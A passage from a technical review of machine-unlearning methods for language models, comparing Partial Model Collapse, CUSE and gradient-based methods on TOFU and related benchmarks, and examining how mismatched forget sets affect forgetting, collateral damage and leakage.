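Authored and elicited forget sets usually contain the answers that the model should stop giving. To make a model forget a woman's diagnosis by gradient ascent, for example, engineers have to put the diagnosis in a training file and train on it repeatedly. Scholten and colleagues object that such training "contradicts the principle of minimizing the use of private data". The objection is clearly strong when the training is meant to protect her privacy.

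They also object to gradient ascent on technical grounds. Suppose a model should forget that John Doe is a carpenter. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "carpenter" when someone asks about his job, but it may also lower it in an unrelated sentence about furniture. And if the model avoids the word too strongly, the avoidance can reveal what the engineers wanted to hide.

An alternative is a forget set that contains only questions. The model supplies the answers, and engineers sample new ones throughout training. This suits developers who can't obtain the original data, or who want to remove an answer that has no single source text. Sampling new answers also keeps the training text current as the model changes.

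### How Partial Model Collapse works

The method is called Partial Model Collapse (PMC). For each batch of forget questions, it repeats four steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each question from the current model.
2. Score each answer with a reward function and choose one, favouring high scores.
3. Compute the ordinary prediction loss on the chosen answer.
4. Add the prediction loss on a batch of retain examples, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and update the model.

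With $\hat x$ for the chosen answer to a forget question $q$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat x\mid q)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\in D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid q)\big].$$

Both terms raise probabilities. The unwanted answer becomes less likely only because the chosen answers become more likely.

In the general version, an answer with reward $r(x_i)$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{r(x_i)/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the choice stricter. In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues simply took the answer with the highest reward, and the first one drawn in case of a tie. Their main reward measures how little an answer overlaps with the one the model gave before unlearning:

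$$r(x)=1-\text{ROUGE-L}(x,y),$$

where $y$ is the original model's answer when it always picks the likeliest next token.

In the earlier birthplace example, the original answer is "She was born in Leeds", and the small remaining probability now belongs to the same sentence with a wrong city. The table's figures hold if, in each round, engineers draw five samples, keep the one with the highest reward, and fit the model exactly to the resulting distribution, though real training moves more slowly.

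| Answer | Reward | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Leeds is her birthplace | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| I'm not sure | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| She was born in York | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The probability that the model outputs the fact falls from 0.80 to 0.42 after one round and 0.02 after two. The second wording disappears without anyone having to list it, which is an advantage over gradient ascent on a single sentence.

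The second wording gains probability in the first round, though. It shares only one word with the original answer, so its reward is 0.8, while the false answer about York shares four words and gets 0.2. The reward measures how much the wording changes, so a true statement in new words can earn a higher reward than a false one in the old words. If answers expressing uncertainty were very rare and the second wording still had probability 0.30, engineers who drew five samples would train towards "Leeds is her birthplace" about 83% of the time.

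### Why selection gives the process a direction

The name comes from model collapse, the loss of variety when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output. Scholten and colleagues start with a simple case, a model that is only a list of categories with probabilities. Fitting it means counting how often each category occurs in the data. They keep some fixed examples of the categories they want, add $n$ examples sampled from the current model, refit, and repeat. Lemma 1 states that the probability of every unwanted category goes to zero.

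The proof depends on finite sampling. A category with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 draws about 37% of the time. If it is missing from both the draws and the fixed data, the refitted model gives it probability zero and can never produce it again. The wanted categories can't disappear this way because the fixed examples return in every round. The process is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with states that it cannot leave.

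The fixed examples also determine the direction of the collapse. If there are as many of them as there are samples, they halve the expected share of every unwanted category in each round, and chance then removes what is left. Without them, the process would still collapse onto a single category, but chance would determine which one, and it could be the secret.

Lemma 1 does not apply directly to a language model, because a softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and training on other questions can make a lost answer likely again. PMC also has no fixed examples of good answers to the forget questions. It needs something else to guide training, because training on unselected samples leaves the model unchanged on average, as the earlier calculation showed for gradient ascent.

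That source is the reward. Under ideal conditions, one round multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its competition:

$$p_{t+1}(x\mid q)=p_t(x\mid q)\;\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{r(x_i)}}\right].$$

The factor is 1, and nothing changes, if there is only one sample or every answer earns the same reward. When rewards differ, the factor is above 1 for the best answers and below 1 for the worst. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ therefore rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero (Theorem 1). In the limit, the model gives only answers with the highest possible reward.

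The theorem requires that the original model already gives some probability to such answers, because PMC can only multiply that probability, and zero stays zero. If a model put all its probability on one sentence containing the secret, PMC could not change its answer. Scholten and colleagues did not see this happen in practice. A good answer also has to appear among the samples. The small model Phi-1.5 needed at least 10 samples per question to reach the maximum reward, and with 10 it did so only in the eighth pass through the data. With fewer, it converged to answers with lower rewards, and Scholten and colleagues note that a judge would then have to decide whether it had forgotten anything. In the Leeds example, "Leeds is her birthplace" is an answer of this kind.

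Theorem 1 also assumes there is no sampling error, whereas sampling error is what makes categories vanish in Lemma 1, so the two results describe different mechanisms. More samples slow the loss of information in Lemma 1, but in PMC they make a high-reward answer easier to find. The outcome in PMC can fairly be called "collapse", but it is caused mostly by selection.

A third assumption is that forget questions and retain questions can be treated separately. In a real model they share parameters, so changing the answers to one set can affect the answers to the other. In the experiments, utility dropped when the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then quickly recovered. A developer who stopped training during the drop would have a damaged model.

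### The trade-off on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues tested PMC on the largest TOFU task, which covers 400 questions about 20 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it, and compared PMC with gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and training on "I don't know" answers. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. This took too much compute for Gemma, so they ran each of its combinations once and left out DPO and NPO.

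They measured forgetting by the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, on the forget questions and paraphrases of them. "Unlearn quality" is 1 minus the average overlap. Utility is the average overlap on retained authors, real authors and world facts. On all three models, PMC gave the best combinations of unlearn quality and utility. The other methods either left more of the answers in place or damaged the rest of the model while removing them.

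PMC had an advantage in this test because its reward is almost the same as the measure of forgetting, and none of the other methods trained directly on that measure. The fine-tuned models reproduced the TOFU answers nearly word for word, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on the forget set. Rewarding distance from the original answer therefore also rewarded distance from the true answer, which is what unlearn quality measures.

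A perfect score is also not what a model without the knowledge would get. Scholten and colleagues report scores for the three models before they had learned anything about the invented authors:

| Model | Unlearn quality before learning TOFU | After learning TOFU, before unlearning | Utility before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
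| Gemma-3-12b-it | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

A Llama model that had never read about these authors scored 0.75, because a reasonable guess repeats words from the question that also appear in the true answer. PMC pushes the score towards 1, which means the model's answer shares no words with the true one. A model that scores near 1 has stopped giving the old answers, but it doesn't behave like a model that never learned them.

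The models mostly lost little general ability. On MMLU, Llama fell from 60.4% to 59.2% and Gemma from 71.5% to 69.3%. The largest drop was Phi's on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.2% to 68.9%. These comparisons use the models from before they were trained on TOFU as the baseline, so some of the loss may come from that training.

### Leakage when someone keeps asking

A model's most likely answer can be harmless while less likely answers still contain the information it was meant to forget. Scholten and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each forget question from unlearned versions of Llama and recorded the highest overlap with the correct answer. PMC leaked far less than DPO, NPO and SimNPO, and for nearly every question, none of its answers overlapped with the correct one.

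The model trained on "I don't know" also did well at first. But when the researchers fixed the opening words of the reply so that it could not begin with its usual refusal, the model often gave the answer. PMC did well in this test too. Scholten and colleagues credit the resampling, which acts on many different answers instead of one fixed sentence.

There may be a simpler explanation. They mention elsewhere that Llama typically collapsed to ending its reply immediately on the forget questions and their paraphrases, leaving an empty answer. An empty answer earns the full reward because it shares no words with the original, and a model that returns nothing cannot leak under repeated sampling. A company may find this acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether PMC would resist the same tests if the model had to produce useful replies.

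### What training against the answer leaves behind

The stronger evidence for PMC concerns side effects that the usual benchmarks miss. To test the carpenter problem, Scholten and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages and picked out the tokens that also occur in the TOFU forget set. They compared each token's probability in its Wikipedia context with its probability under a model trained only on the retained authors.

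After NPO, the probability of these tokens was 0.12 lower on average, and many tokens to which the comparison model assigned a probability near one had dropped to almost zero. After PMC, the differences were small and centred on zero. The passages have nothing to do with the invented authors, so the drops after NPO are collateral damage, which a quiz about facts would probably not detect.

Scholten and colleagues applied NPO's loss to whole answers, including ordinary words. They did not test the token-selection methods described earlier, which should reduce this damage. Their result is therefore evidence against training on whole answers, and weaker evidence against using the answer at all.

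Their multiple-choice test addresses the second worry, that an answer can become suspiciously unlikely. They used ChatGPT to select 84 factual questions from the forget set and give each four answer options. The correct option was a rewording of the original answer. They then scored each option by the probability the unlearned model assigned to it, and guessed that the least likely one was correct.

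If the model lacked the knowledge, this guess would be right about 25% of the time. After NPO, it was right much more often on questions where one option had a very low probability. PMC showed no such pattern. NPO had made the true answer less likely than the false ones, so someone who knew this could recover the answer by picking the option with the lowest probability.

Making a true answer too unlikely can reveal it, because someone can compare candidate answers and look for the one with an unusually low probability. The truth ratio used by Maini and colleagues implies that true and false answers should end up about equally likely, but NPO can push the true answer below that point. The danger is greatest for facts with few possible values, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis. To recover a home address this way, a person would first have to include the right address among the candidates.

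Both tests used single runs of Phi-1.5 and compared PMC only with NPO. They show that the two side effects occur, but not how common they are across models and settings.

### What the model says afterwards

According to Scholten and colleagues, the new answers fall into three groups: inventions, gibberish and general refusals such as "There is no public information". Llama's empty replies are a fourth group. All four kinds appear because each can earn a high reward by having no overlap with the original answer, and Theorem 1 includes no preference among high-reward answers. Which kind is most common depends on which answers the model was already likely to produce.

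Some of these results are better than others. A refusal protects the person, although "There is no public information" may be false. Gibberish also protects her, but it makes the product look broken. A made-up answer replaces a true statement about her with a false one. Yuan and colleagues saw this legal risk in models that hallucinate after retraining. Scholten and colleagues suggest that future rewards could favour refusals or penalize made-up answers and gibberish.

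Yoon and colleagues class PMC as knowledge editing rather than unlearning, because it overwrites an answer instead of removing the influence of the data. They also cite earlier work in which a little further training, or storing a model's parameters with less precision, brought back information that seemed to be gone.

Scholten and colleagues largely accept the distinction. They aim to remove information from the model's outputs and offer no guarantee about what remains inside the model. They have not tested whether further training restores the answers, and they call it an open question whether PMC brings a model closer to one that never saw the data. In reply to critics who treat the retrained model as the only standard, they argue that matching it would not always solve the problem, because a model can produce unwanted information it never trained on, for example by inferring it from other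 data. They add that retraining gives a somewhat different model each time, so a single retrained model is an unreliable reference.

PMC could count as a success for someone mainly concerned with what strangers can get the model to say, if the new answers are acceptable. It does not satisfy a request to remove the influence of particular documents, and the TOFU results don't test whether that influence is gone.

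### Current answers with corrections at each token

PMC changes several things at once, so its results don't isolate the benefit of sampling new answers. *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using models that answer questions about images. Its test data, MLLMU-Bench, contain portraits and profiles of invented people.

Like PMC, CUSE samples an answer from the current model at each stage, but it trains on each position in the answer rather than rating the whole answer. Training pulls the current model's next-token probabilities at each position towards those of a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model. The teacher receives the same question, along with a model refusal and extra instructions not to reveal anything about the person. For retained questions, different instructions tell the teacher to restate the correct answer faithfully.

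CUSE also gives some tokens more weight. The researchers make a second version of each question in which they replace the evidence of who the person is, for example by swapping the face or the name. They then compare the probability $p_0$ that the original model gives each token $y_t$ with the real question $x$ and with the altered one $x'$. The logarithm of the ratio measures how sensitive the token is:

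$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{p_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid x',\,y_{<t})}.$$

A token such as the person's profession becomes much less likely when the face changes, while the probability of "the" stays almost the same. In the main experiments, the most sensitive tokens count three times as much as the least sensitive ones.

Ding and colleagues then removed one part at a time. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when it had to forget 5% of the profiles:

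| Version | Multiple-choice accuracy, forget set | ROUGE-L, forget set | Multiple-choice accuracy, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.2% | 0.645 | 60.7% |
| Fixed responses | 57.0% | 0.372 | 60.3% |
| Current responses, equal weights | 24.0% | 0.192 | 59.7% |
| Current responses, random weights | 28.0% | 0.227 | 58.7% |
| Full method | 11.2% | 0.129 | 60.5% |

Accuracy on the forget set barely changed with fixed responses but fell to 11.2% with responses sampled from the current model, which kept almost all its knowledge of the other profiles. Ding and colleagues argue that fixed responses miss new ways the model reveals information as it changes. The weighting also helped, since forget-set accuracy was 24.0% without it.

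This is the most direct evidence for resampling, but the gap of nearly 46 points probably overstates how much resampling helps in general. Gradient ascent and NPO also train on fixed responses, and in the same benchmark they reduced accuracy to 38.4% and 33.6%, though with much more damage to the retained profiles. A model can therefore forget when trained on fixed responses, but they may be a poor match for a loss that corrects each token of a reply, because the model gets no correction on the replies it has started to give instead.

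The final figure of 11.2% would be below chance on a test with four options, which suggests that many replies were refusals and counted as wrong. In a published example, the model replies that it cannot provide information about the person's profession. CUSE trains the model to respond this way, so a low score indicates that it has learned to decline. We can't tell from the score whether the original model's knowledge is still there.

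### What sampling costs and what it leaves to people

The leakage experiment with PMC used 400 questions, 20 samples per question and 20 passes, for a total of 160,000 generated answers. On one high-end processor, 20 passes took up to 40 minutes for Phi-1.5 and about 20 minutes for Llama, while 10 passes took about 200 minutes for the larger Gemma model. PMC was slower than the other methods on Phi and took about as long on Llama and Gemma. Llama's runs were short partly because it gave empty answers, which take almost no time to generate.

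Hours of computation are unlikely to be the obstacle for a company that handles one request. Besides the samples, CUSE needs the teacher's predictions and an altered version of each question, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation.

Sampling at every step may not be the best schedule. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, adapted PMC to stop coding models from recommending software packages that don't exist. They found resampling at every step unstable, so they use each batch of samples for several training steps before drawing a new one, which they describe as crucial to their results. The reasons for using current answers are therefore reasons to avoid very old ones, and a slightly outdated set may work better than one that changes constantly.

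The reward is a harder problem. An authored forget set states which answers are unwanted, but with PMC the reward has to identify them. Rewarding any change of wording fails when it selects a truthful rewording. The reward also complicates the privacy argument. Engineers don't train towards the original answer as such, but they have to record it and compare every sample with it, and on TOFU it was almost identical to the secret. The chosen answer may also state the secret in the early rounds, as it does 42% of the time in round one of the Leeds example. Scholten and colleagues admit that early samples may contain sensitive information, but expect the model to move away from it quickly.

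They also tried a reward that doesn't need the original answer. It favours the sample least similar to the others, on the assumption that the secret is the model's most frequent answer. On Llama this seemed to preserve more utility, and the researchers judged from reading the answers that the secrets were gone, but they did not measure this systematically. RULE, as described in *Leak@$k$* (2025), instead tries to eliminate the sampled answers that leak, which requires someone to recognize a leak.

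Finally, someone still has to choose the questions. Spracklen and colleagues point out that PMC was designed for a finite target known in advance. Invented package names can't be listed in advance, so their method keeps producing variations of prompts that have led the model to invent packages and drops those that no longer do. They report an 88% reduction in invented packages. But they can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a public registry. No registry lists the facts a model has learned about a private person, so finding questions and scoring answers would both be harder.

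PMC also relies more on source text when the target is a document. In a small trial on news articles, Scholten and colleagues cut sentences at random points, had the model complete them, and trained on the completions that differed most from the original model's. The forget set then consisted of the beginnings of real sentences, so a developer would need the articles to build it. The researchers treat the trial as a demonstration and draw no conclusions from its results.

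## When the forget set and the model's knowledge differ

The main reason to question a model before unlearning, or to keep sampling from it, is the claim that a forget set must match what the model knows. Kim and colleagues tested this claim with separate runs for the two kinds of mismatch: omission, where the set leaves out facts the model knows, and overreach, where it includes facts the model never learned.

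### The three-way experiment

To control what the model knew, Kim and colleagues took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and sorted 15 of the question-answer pairs about each one into three groups of five:

- facts that the model learns and a user asks to remove
- facts that the model learns but the user leaves out
- facts that the user asks to remove but the model never learns

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the first two groups, along with all 20 pairs for each of the other 180 authors. The facts about those 180 authors, called the retained facts, served only to measure damage. The researchers then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps. The omission run used the 100 facts in the first group, and the overreach run used those plus the 100 facts the model had never learned.

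The table gives the average probability of the correct answers. "Requested" refers only to facts the model had learned, in both runs.

| Step | Omission run: requested | Omission run: omitted | Omission run: retained | Overreach run: requested | Overreach run: omitted | Overreach run: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
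| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.623 | 0.734 | 0.744 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.410 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.435 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

### Facts missing from the forget set

By the end of the omission run, the requested facts had fallen to 0.312, the omitted facts to 0.624 and the retained facts to 0.658. The omitted facts fell only about as far as facts about unrelated authors. The model's written answers followed the same pattern, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.424 for requested facts, 0.631 for omitted facts and 0.640 for retained facts. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured a score of about 0.38 for the same model before it had learned anything about the authors. Only the requested facts came close to that level.

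To separate spreading from general damage, Kim and colleagues start from the first-order estimate given earlier, in which a small step of gradient ascent on a set $F$ changes the loss on another set $D$ by about $\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$. From this they build two measures, both of which subtract the damage to retained facts. The targeted forgetting effect is the extra harm to requested facts:

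$$E_{\text{tf}}\approx\eta\big(\lVert g_{\text{req}}\rVert^2-\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{ret}}\rangle\big).$$

The entity generalization effect is the extra harm to omitted facts about the same people:

$$E_{\text{eg}}\approx\eta\big(\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{om}}\rangle-\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{ret}}\rangle\big).$$

They recalculated both at every step. The first rose sharply, while the second stayed near zero.

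The omitted facts lost more than a third of their probability, even though the value is near zero. The retained facts also concern invented authors, and the model learned them in the same round of fine-tuning from questions in the same style. The second measure treats forgetting that affects all of these authors equally as general damage and excludes it. The experiment therefore shows that forgetting did not favour facts about the same person, but it does not show that forgetting stayed within the list.

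### Facts the model never learned

The overreach run did more damage than the comparison run. At step 60, it scored 0.412 versus 0.658 on retained facts, and its probability of correct answers about real authors was 0.004 versus 0.063.

Comparing two runs at the same step can mislead if one has forgotten more than the other. These two runs had forgotten similar amounts from step 24 onwards, and adjusting for the remaining difference changes little. By interpolation between steps, the overreach run's retained facts would have been at about 0.42 when its requested facts reached 0.312. When its requested facts were at 0.442, its retained facts would have been at about 0.52, compared with 0.749 in the omission run.

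The first-order formula helps to explain the gap. The two groups in the overreach set are the same size, so their gradients get equal weight in the estimated damage to retained facts:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D_{\text{ret}})\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{req}},g_{\text{ret}}\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{new}},g_{\text{ret}}\rangle ,$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient on the facts the model never learned. Kim and colleagues found the second product to be much larger than the first throughout training. This fits the earlier calculation for an improbable target, where gradient ascent took its largest steps on answers the model hardly ever gave.

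The damage looks milder in the text the models wrote. At step 60, the ROUGE-L score on retained facts was 0.640 in the omission run and 0.609 in the overreach run. On real authors, the scores were 0.776 and 0.750. Even before unlearning, the correct answers about real authors had a probability of only 0.058, although the ROUGE-L score was 0.886. The model could probably give most of the answers but assigned higher probability to other wordings. The fall in probability to 0.004 therefore exaggerates how much knowledge the model lost.

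The overreach set was also twice as large as the omission set, and Kim and colleagues did not report a run on 200 facts that the model had learned. Some of the damage attributed to unknown facts may therefore come from training against more text. In their main TOFU experiment, gradient ascent on the 400 original pairs, all of which the model knew, left the retained facts at 0.331 when the forget facts stood at 0.303. That is more damage than the overreach run did, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

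Both runs used plain gradient ascent without a retain set, so nothing in training counteracted the loss of retained facts. With a retain loss, the same 400 pairs left the score on retained facts at 0.843. The three-way experiment can therefore suggest which forget sets damage the model more, but not how much damage would remain after ordinary precautions. A retain loss might also make omission worse, if training on facts about other authors helped the model recover the omitted ones.

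### The same measures on elicited forget sets

Kim and colleagues then applied their measures to three elicited sets: a "free recall" set of pairs requested in one prompt, an RWKU-style set, and their own CONFS set of short, checked facts. For each set, they counted the requested facts that matched nothing in the original TOFU data.

| Forget set | Share outside the original data | Rise in retain loss | Similarity of gradients | Entity generalization effect | Targeted forgetting effect |
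|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The similarity column gives the cosine between the gradients on the outside facts and on the retained facts. A cosine depends only on direction, so the pattern isn't just a result of differences in gradient length. In the last two columns, a value of 1 means that a step harms the requested facts as much as expected and leaves the retained facts unchanged. For the entity generalization effect, a value near zero again means that forgetting did not favour omitted facts about the same people.

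The damage rises with the share of outside facts, as the theory predicts, but the three sets also differ in size and style, so they are weak evidence for a trend. Even in the best set, more than half of the facts are outside the original data. If every outside fact were as harmful as one that had never appeared in the model's training data, CONFS should have caused serious damage, but it raised the retain loss by only 0.11 from a starting value of 0.45.

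One reason is that the strict matching rule makes the 54% an overstatement. The CONFS consistency check also leaves mostly answers that the model gives readily, so gradient ascent takes smaller steps against them. Reliably giving the listed answer seems to protect the model, whether or not the answer was in its training data.

The ranking in this table doesn't carry over to full unlearning runs. Free recall looks by far the most harmful here, but after full runs of gradient ascent it left retained facts at 0.527, while the RWKU-style set left them at 0.368. The diagnostics probably describe only the beginning of training. Kim and colleagues sum the loss over all tokens in an answer, so a starting loss of 0.45 and a starting token probability of 0.989 imply answers of about 40 tokens. A rise of 3.53 in the loss would lower the typical token probability only to about 0.91. The RWKU-style set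 also has 4,000 pairs, compared with 392 for free recall, so if each set received the same number of passes, the RWKU-style set did less damage per step but over about ten times as many steps.

### Results with other forget losses

Ma and colleagues provide a useful comparison because their two forget sets were the same size. They also used TOFU and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but unlearned one author at a time and averaged the results over 20 authors. For each author, they compared the 20 original question-answer pairs with 20 pairs elicited from the model. To produce the elicited pairs, the model wrote questions, answered them and kept only the answers it confirmed in five separate checks.

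Ma and colleagues ran five unlearning methods on both sets. Four of them also used a retain set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the probability of correct answers about the target author and about other invented authors. Both probabilities were 0.991 before unlearning.

| Method | Target author, original set | Target author, elicited set | Other authors, original set | Other authors, elicited set |
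|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.783 | 0.477 |
| Gradient difference | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.944 | 0.714 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain loss | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Refusal training with DPO | 0.349 | 0.376 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.034 | 0.508 | 0.880 | 0.860 |

Gradient difference gives the fairest comparison, since both sets lowered the score on the target author's facts to about the same level. The score on other authors' facts was 0.944 after training on the original set and 0.714 after training on the elicited set. This gap is the best support for the view that a mismatched set causes extra damage, because it appears with a retain loss and equal numbers of pairs.

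With NPO, the two sets did similar damage to the model's knowledge of other authors, but the target's facts still scored 0.508 after unlearning with the elicited set, so the mismatch mostly made forgetting less complete. With refusal training, the two sets differed little on either measure. The harm from a mismatch therefore seems to depend on the forget loss.

The elicited set both leaves out original facts and adds other material, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. The runs also stopped at different points, because Ma and colleagues recorded each one when its forget quality first peaked.

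They then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the elicited pairs with original ones. This raised coverage, a score based on textual similarity to the original pairs, from 0.31 to 1. Forget quality improved for most methods, while general usefulness stayed about the same. Each replacement added a fact the model had learned and removed one it may not have learned. Because usefulness held steady, the gain seems to have come mainly from including more of the facts the model had learned.

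Asking the model for more pairs was less effective. Going from 10 to 40 pairs raised coverage only from 0.21 to 0.41, but increased the average number of questioning rounds from 1 to about 36. Forget quality improved, but four of the five methods damaged the model more.

### Spread between facts about one person

The results of Ma and colleagues also suggest that forgetting can spread among facts about one person. The elicited set had a coverage of only about 0.31, but gradient ascent on it lowered the average score on the target author's facts to 0.041, while the score on other authors' facts was 0.477. If unlearning had completely erased 31% of the target's facts and lowered the rest only to the level of other authors' facts, the target's average would have been about 0.33. For gradient difference, the same calculation gives 0.49, but the measured score was 0.114.

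These estimates are rough because coverage is not exactly a share of facts, but the gaps are too large to ignore. The effect was weaker with NPO (0.59 calculated, 0.508 measured) and with gradient ascent on the smaller Phi-1.5 (0.43 calculated, 0.344 measured).

This seems to contradict the near-zero spread that Kim and colleagues found. The design of the forget sets may explain the difference. Each step of gradient ascent follows the average gradient over the set. When all 20 pairs concern one author, they share her name and identity, and weakening the model's response to these would also affect other facts about her. When the set has five pairs for each of 20 authors, the pairs mainly share the style of TOFU questions, which questions about the retained authors share too. No one has tested this explanation by varying the number of people and the number of facts per person separately.

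Evidence also suggests that the effects of unlearning knowledge from ordinary pre-training spread somewhat beyond the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and measured how much worse the model became at predicting other passages. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget sets, 3.80 times on other passages on the same topic and 2.42 times on other topics. On a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the loss that Kim and colleagues use, the increase was about 0.45 larger for passages on the same topic than for those on other topics, and about 0.76 larger for the forget passages. NPO and another method, UNDIAL, produced the same order with far smaller increases.

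Multiple-choice accuracy differed much less between near and distant knowledge than perplexity did. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Much of the extra perplexity on related passages may therefore reflect trouble with the topic's vocabulary and style rather than lost facts. Su and colleagues ran this check for only one model and one method.

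Unlearning can also spread to facts that nobody wanted to remove. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGE, which starts from a person's name and queries the target model about that person, then about the things named in its answers. MAGE turns the resulting associations into short questions whose answer is the person's name. On RWKU, unlearning with NPO on this set lowered the score on facts about the target from 0.678 to 0.330, but also the score on closely related subjects from 0.690 to 0.404.

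The score on MMLU, a general exam, barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.412, but the score on TriviaQA's short factual questions fell from 0.406 to 0.166. Training against short answers that are people's names may have made the model worse at giving such answers to any question. Damage to related subjects therefore doesn't prove that forgetting spread between connected facts.

Putting two questions in one prompt can also make forgetting seem to spread when it hasn't. In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) combined a question the model should refuse with one it should answer. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or a similar method, performance on the question it should answer dropped to about the level of a forgotten one. The model still showed the knowledge when that question was asked separately, so a fair test of spread has to ask one question at a time.

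Most of this evidence comes from facts added by brief fine-tuning, which may behave differently from older knowledge. Ma and colleagues compared unlearning invented authors with unlearning celebrities the model already knew. For the invented authors, three of the five methods damaged the model's knowledge of other newly learned people more than the rest of its knowledge. There was no such difference for the celebrities. The retained facts in the three-way experiment were also newly learned, so the damage to them may be greater than a developer would see with real people.

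### When part of the text is enough

Leaving examples out of the forget set does much less harm when the target is a whole subject. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RMU with random samples of the WMDP forget set to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. A 5% sample worked almost as well as the full set and did no more damage to MMLU scores. They saw similar results with NPO and with the books and news articles in MUSE, another benchmark.

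The smaller samples needed more training. RMU normally passes through the full set once, but a 1% sample needed more than 70 passes to produce comparable forgetting. Pal and colleagues also report that models unlearned using small samples may be easier to retrain on the forgotten material.

Part of a forget set can sometimes be enough for unlearning. One proposed explanation is keywords, since training on keywords extracted from the forget set accounted for much of the forgetting. Passages about one scientific field repeat the same terms, so a few passages can stand in for the rest. A person's birthplace, employer and diagnosis have little in common except the person, so it is riskier to assume that a partial list is enough for a privacy request.

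Gaps within a passage also seem to matter less than missing facts. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) hides parts of each forget text and finds that unlearning is largely unaffected until about 30% of the text is missing, presumably because the remaining words still identify the material. This should help a publisher whose copy of a book is incomplete, but not a person who forgot to include her employer in the forget set.

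### What would settle the question

The most useful next experiment would repeat the three-way design with knowledge the model acquired in ordinary pre-training. Researchers would first measure how reliably the model gives each answer, then build equal-sized forget sets from answers it knows well, knows poorly and never gives. A set containing only facts the model knows well would show how much damage comes from size alone. Researchers would also need to vary the number of people in the set and the number of facts about each, since those differences may explain the conflicting results on spread.

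Each fact should contain only one detail, so that a partial match doesn't make it unclear what the set covers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses this rule when it instructs a language model to write forget questions. Researchers should then unlearn each set with gradient difference, NPO, refusal training and RMU, compare the results at the same level of forgetting, and repeat each run several times.

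Anyone building a forget set should also test whether the model can infer a requested fact from facts left out of the set. Suppose a model forgets that Maria is Ana's grandmother but still knows that Rosa is Ana's mother and Maria is Rosa's mother. It could infer the first fact from the other two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with all the supporting facts found for them, and the targets with a smaller selection of supporting facts chosen to break the chains of inference. In Ana's case, removing either remaining fact would break the chain. A forget set may therefore need to include facts that nobody asked to remove.

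A privacy request would need a nearly complete list of what the model knows about the person if the model still knew the omitted facts after each of these methods and facts about other people were equally unaffected. Developers could safely include a few facts they weren't sure the model had learned if, with a retain loss, unknown facts did no more harm than the same number of known ones.

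## Whether forgetting reaches other wordings and repeated sampling

Even a forget set that lists every unwanted fact usually states each one only once. The model could express the same fact in many other sentences. In the earlier example with two wordings, gradient ascent on one of them left the fact almost as likely as before. Researchers test whether trained models behave this way by asking an unlearned model the same question many times, or by asking it in new words and formats.

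### How a clean answer can hide a leak

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This gives one answer per question and makes results easy to reproduce. Chatbots usually sample tokens instead, so users sometimes see less likely answers.

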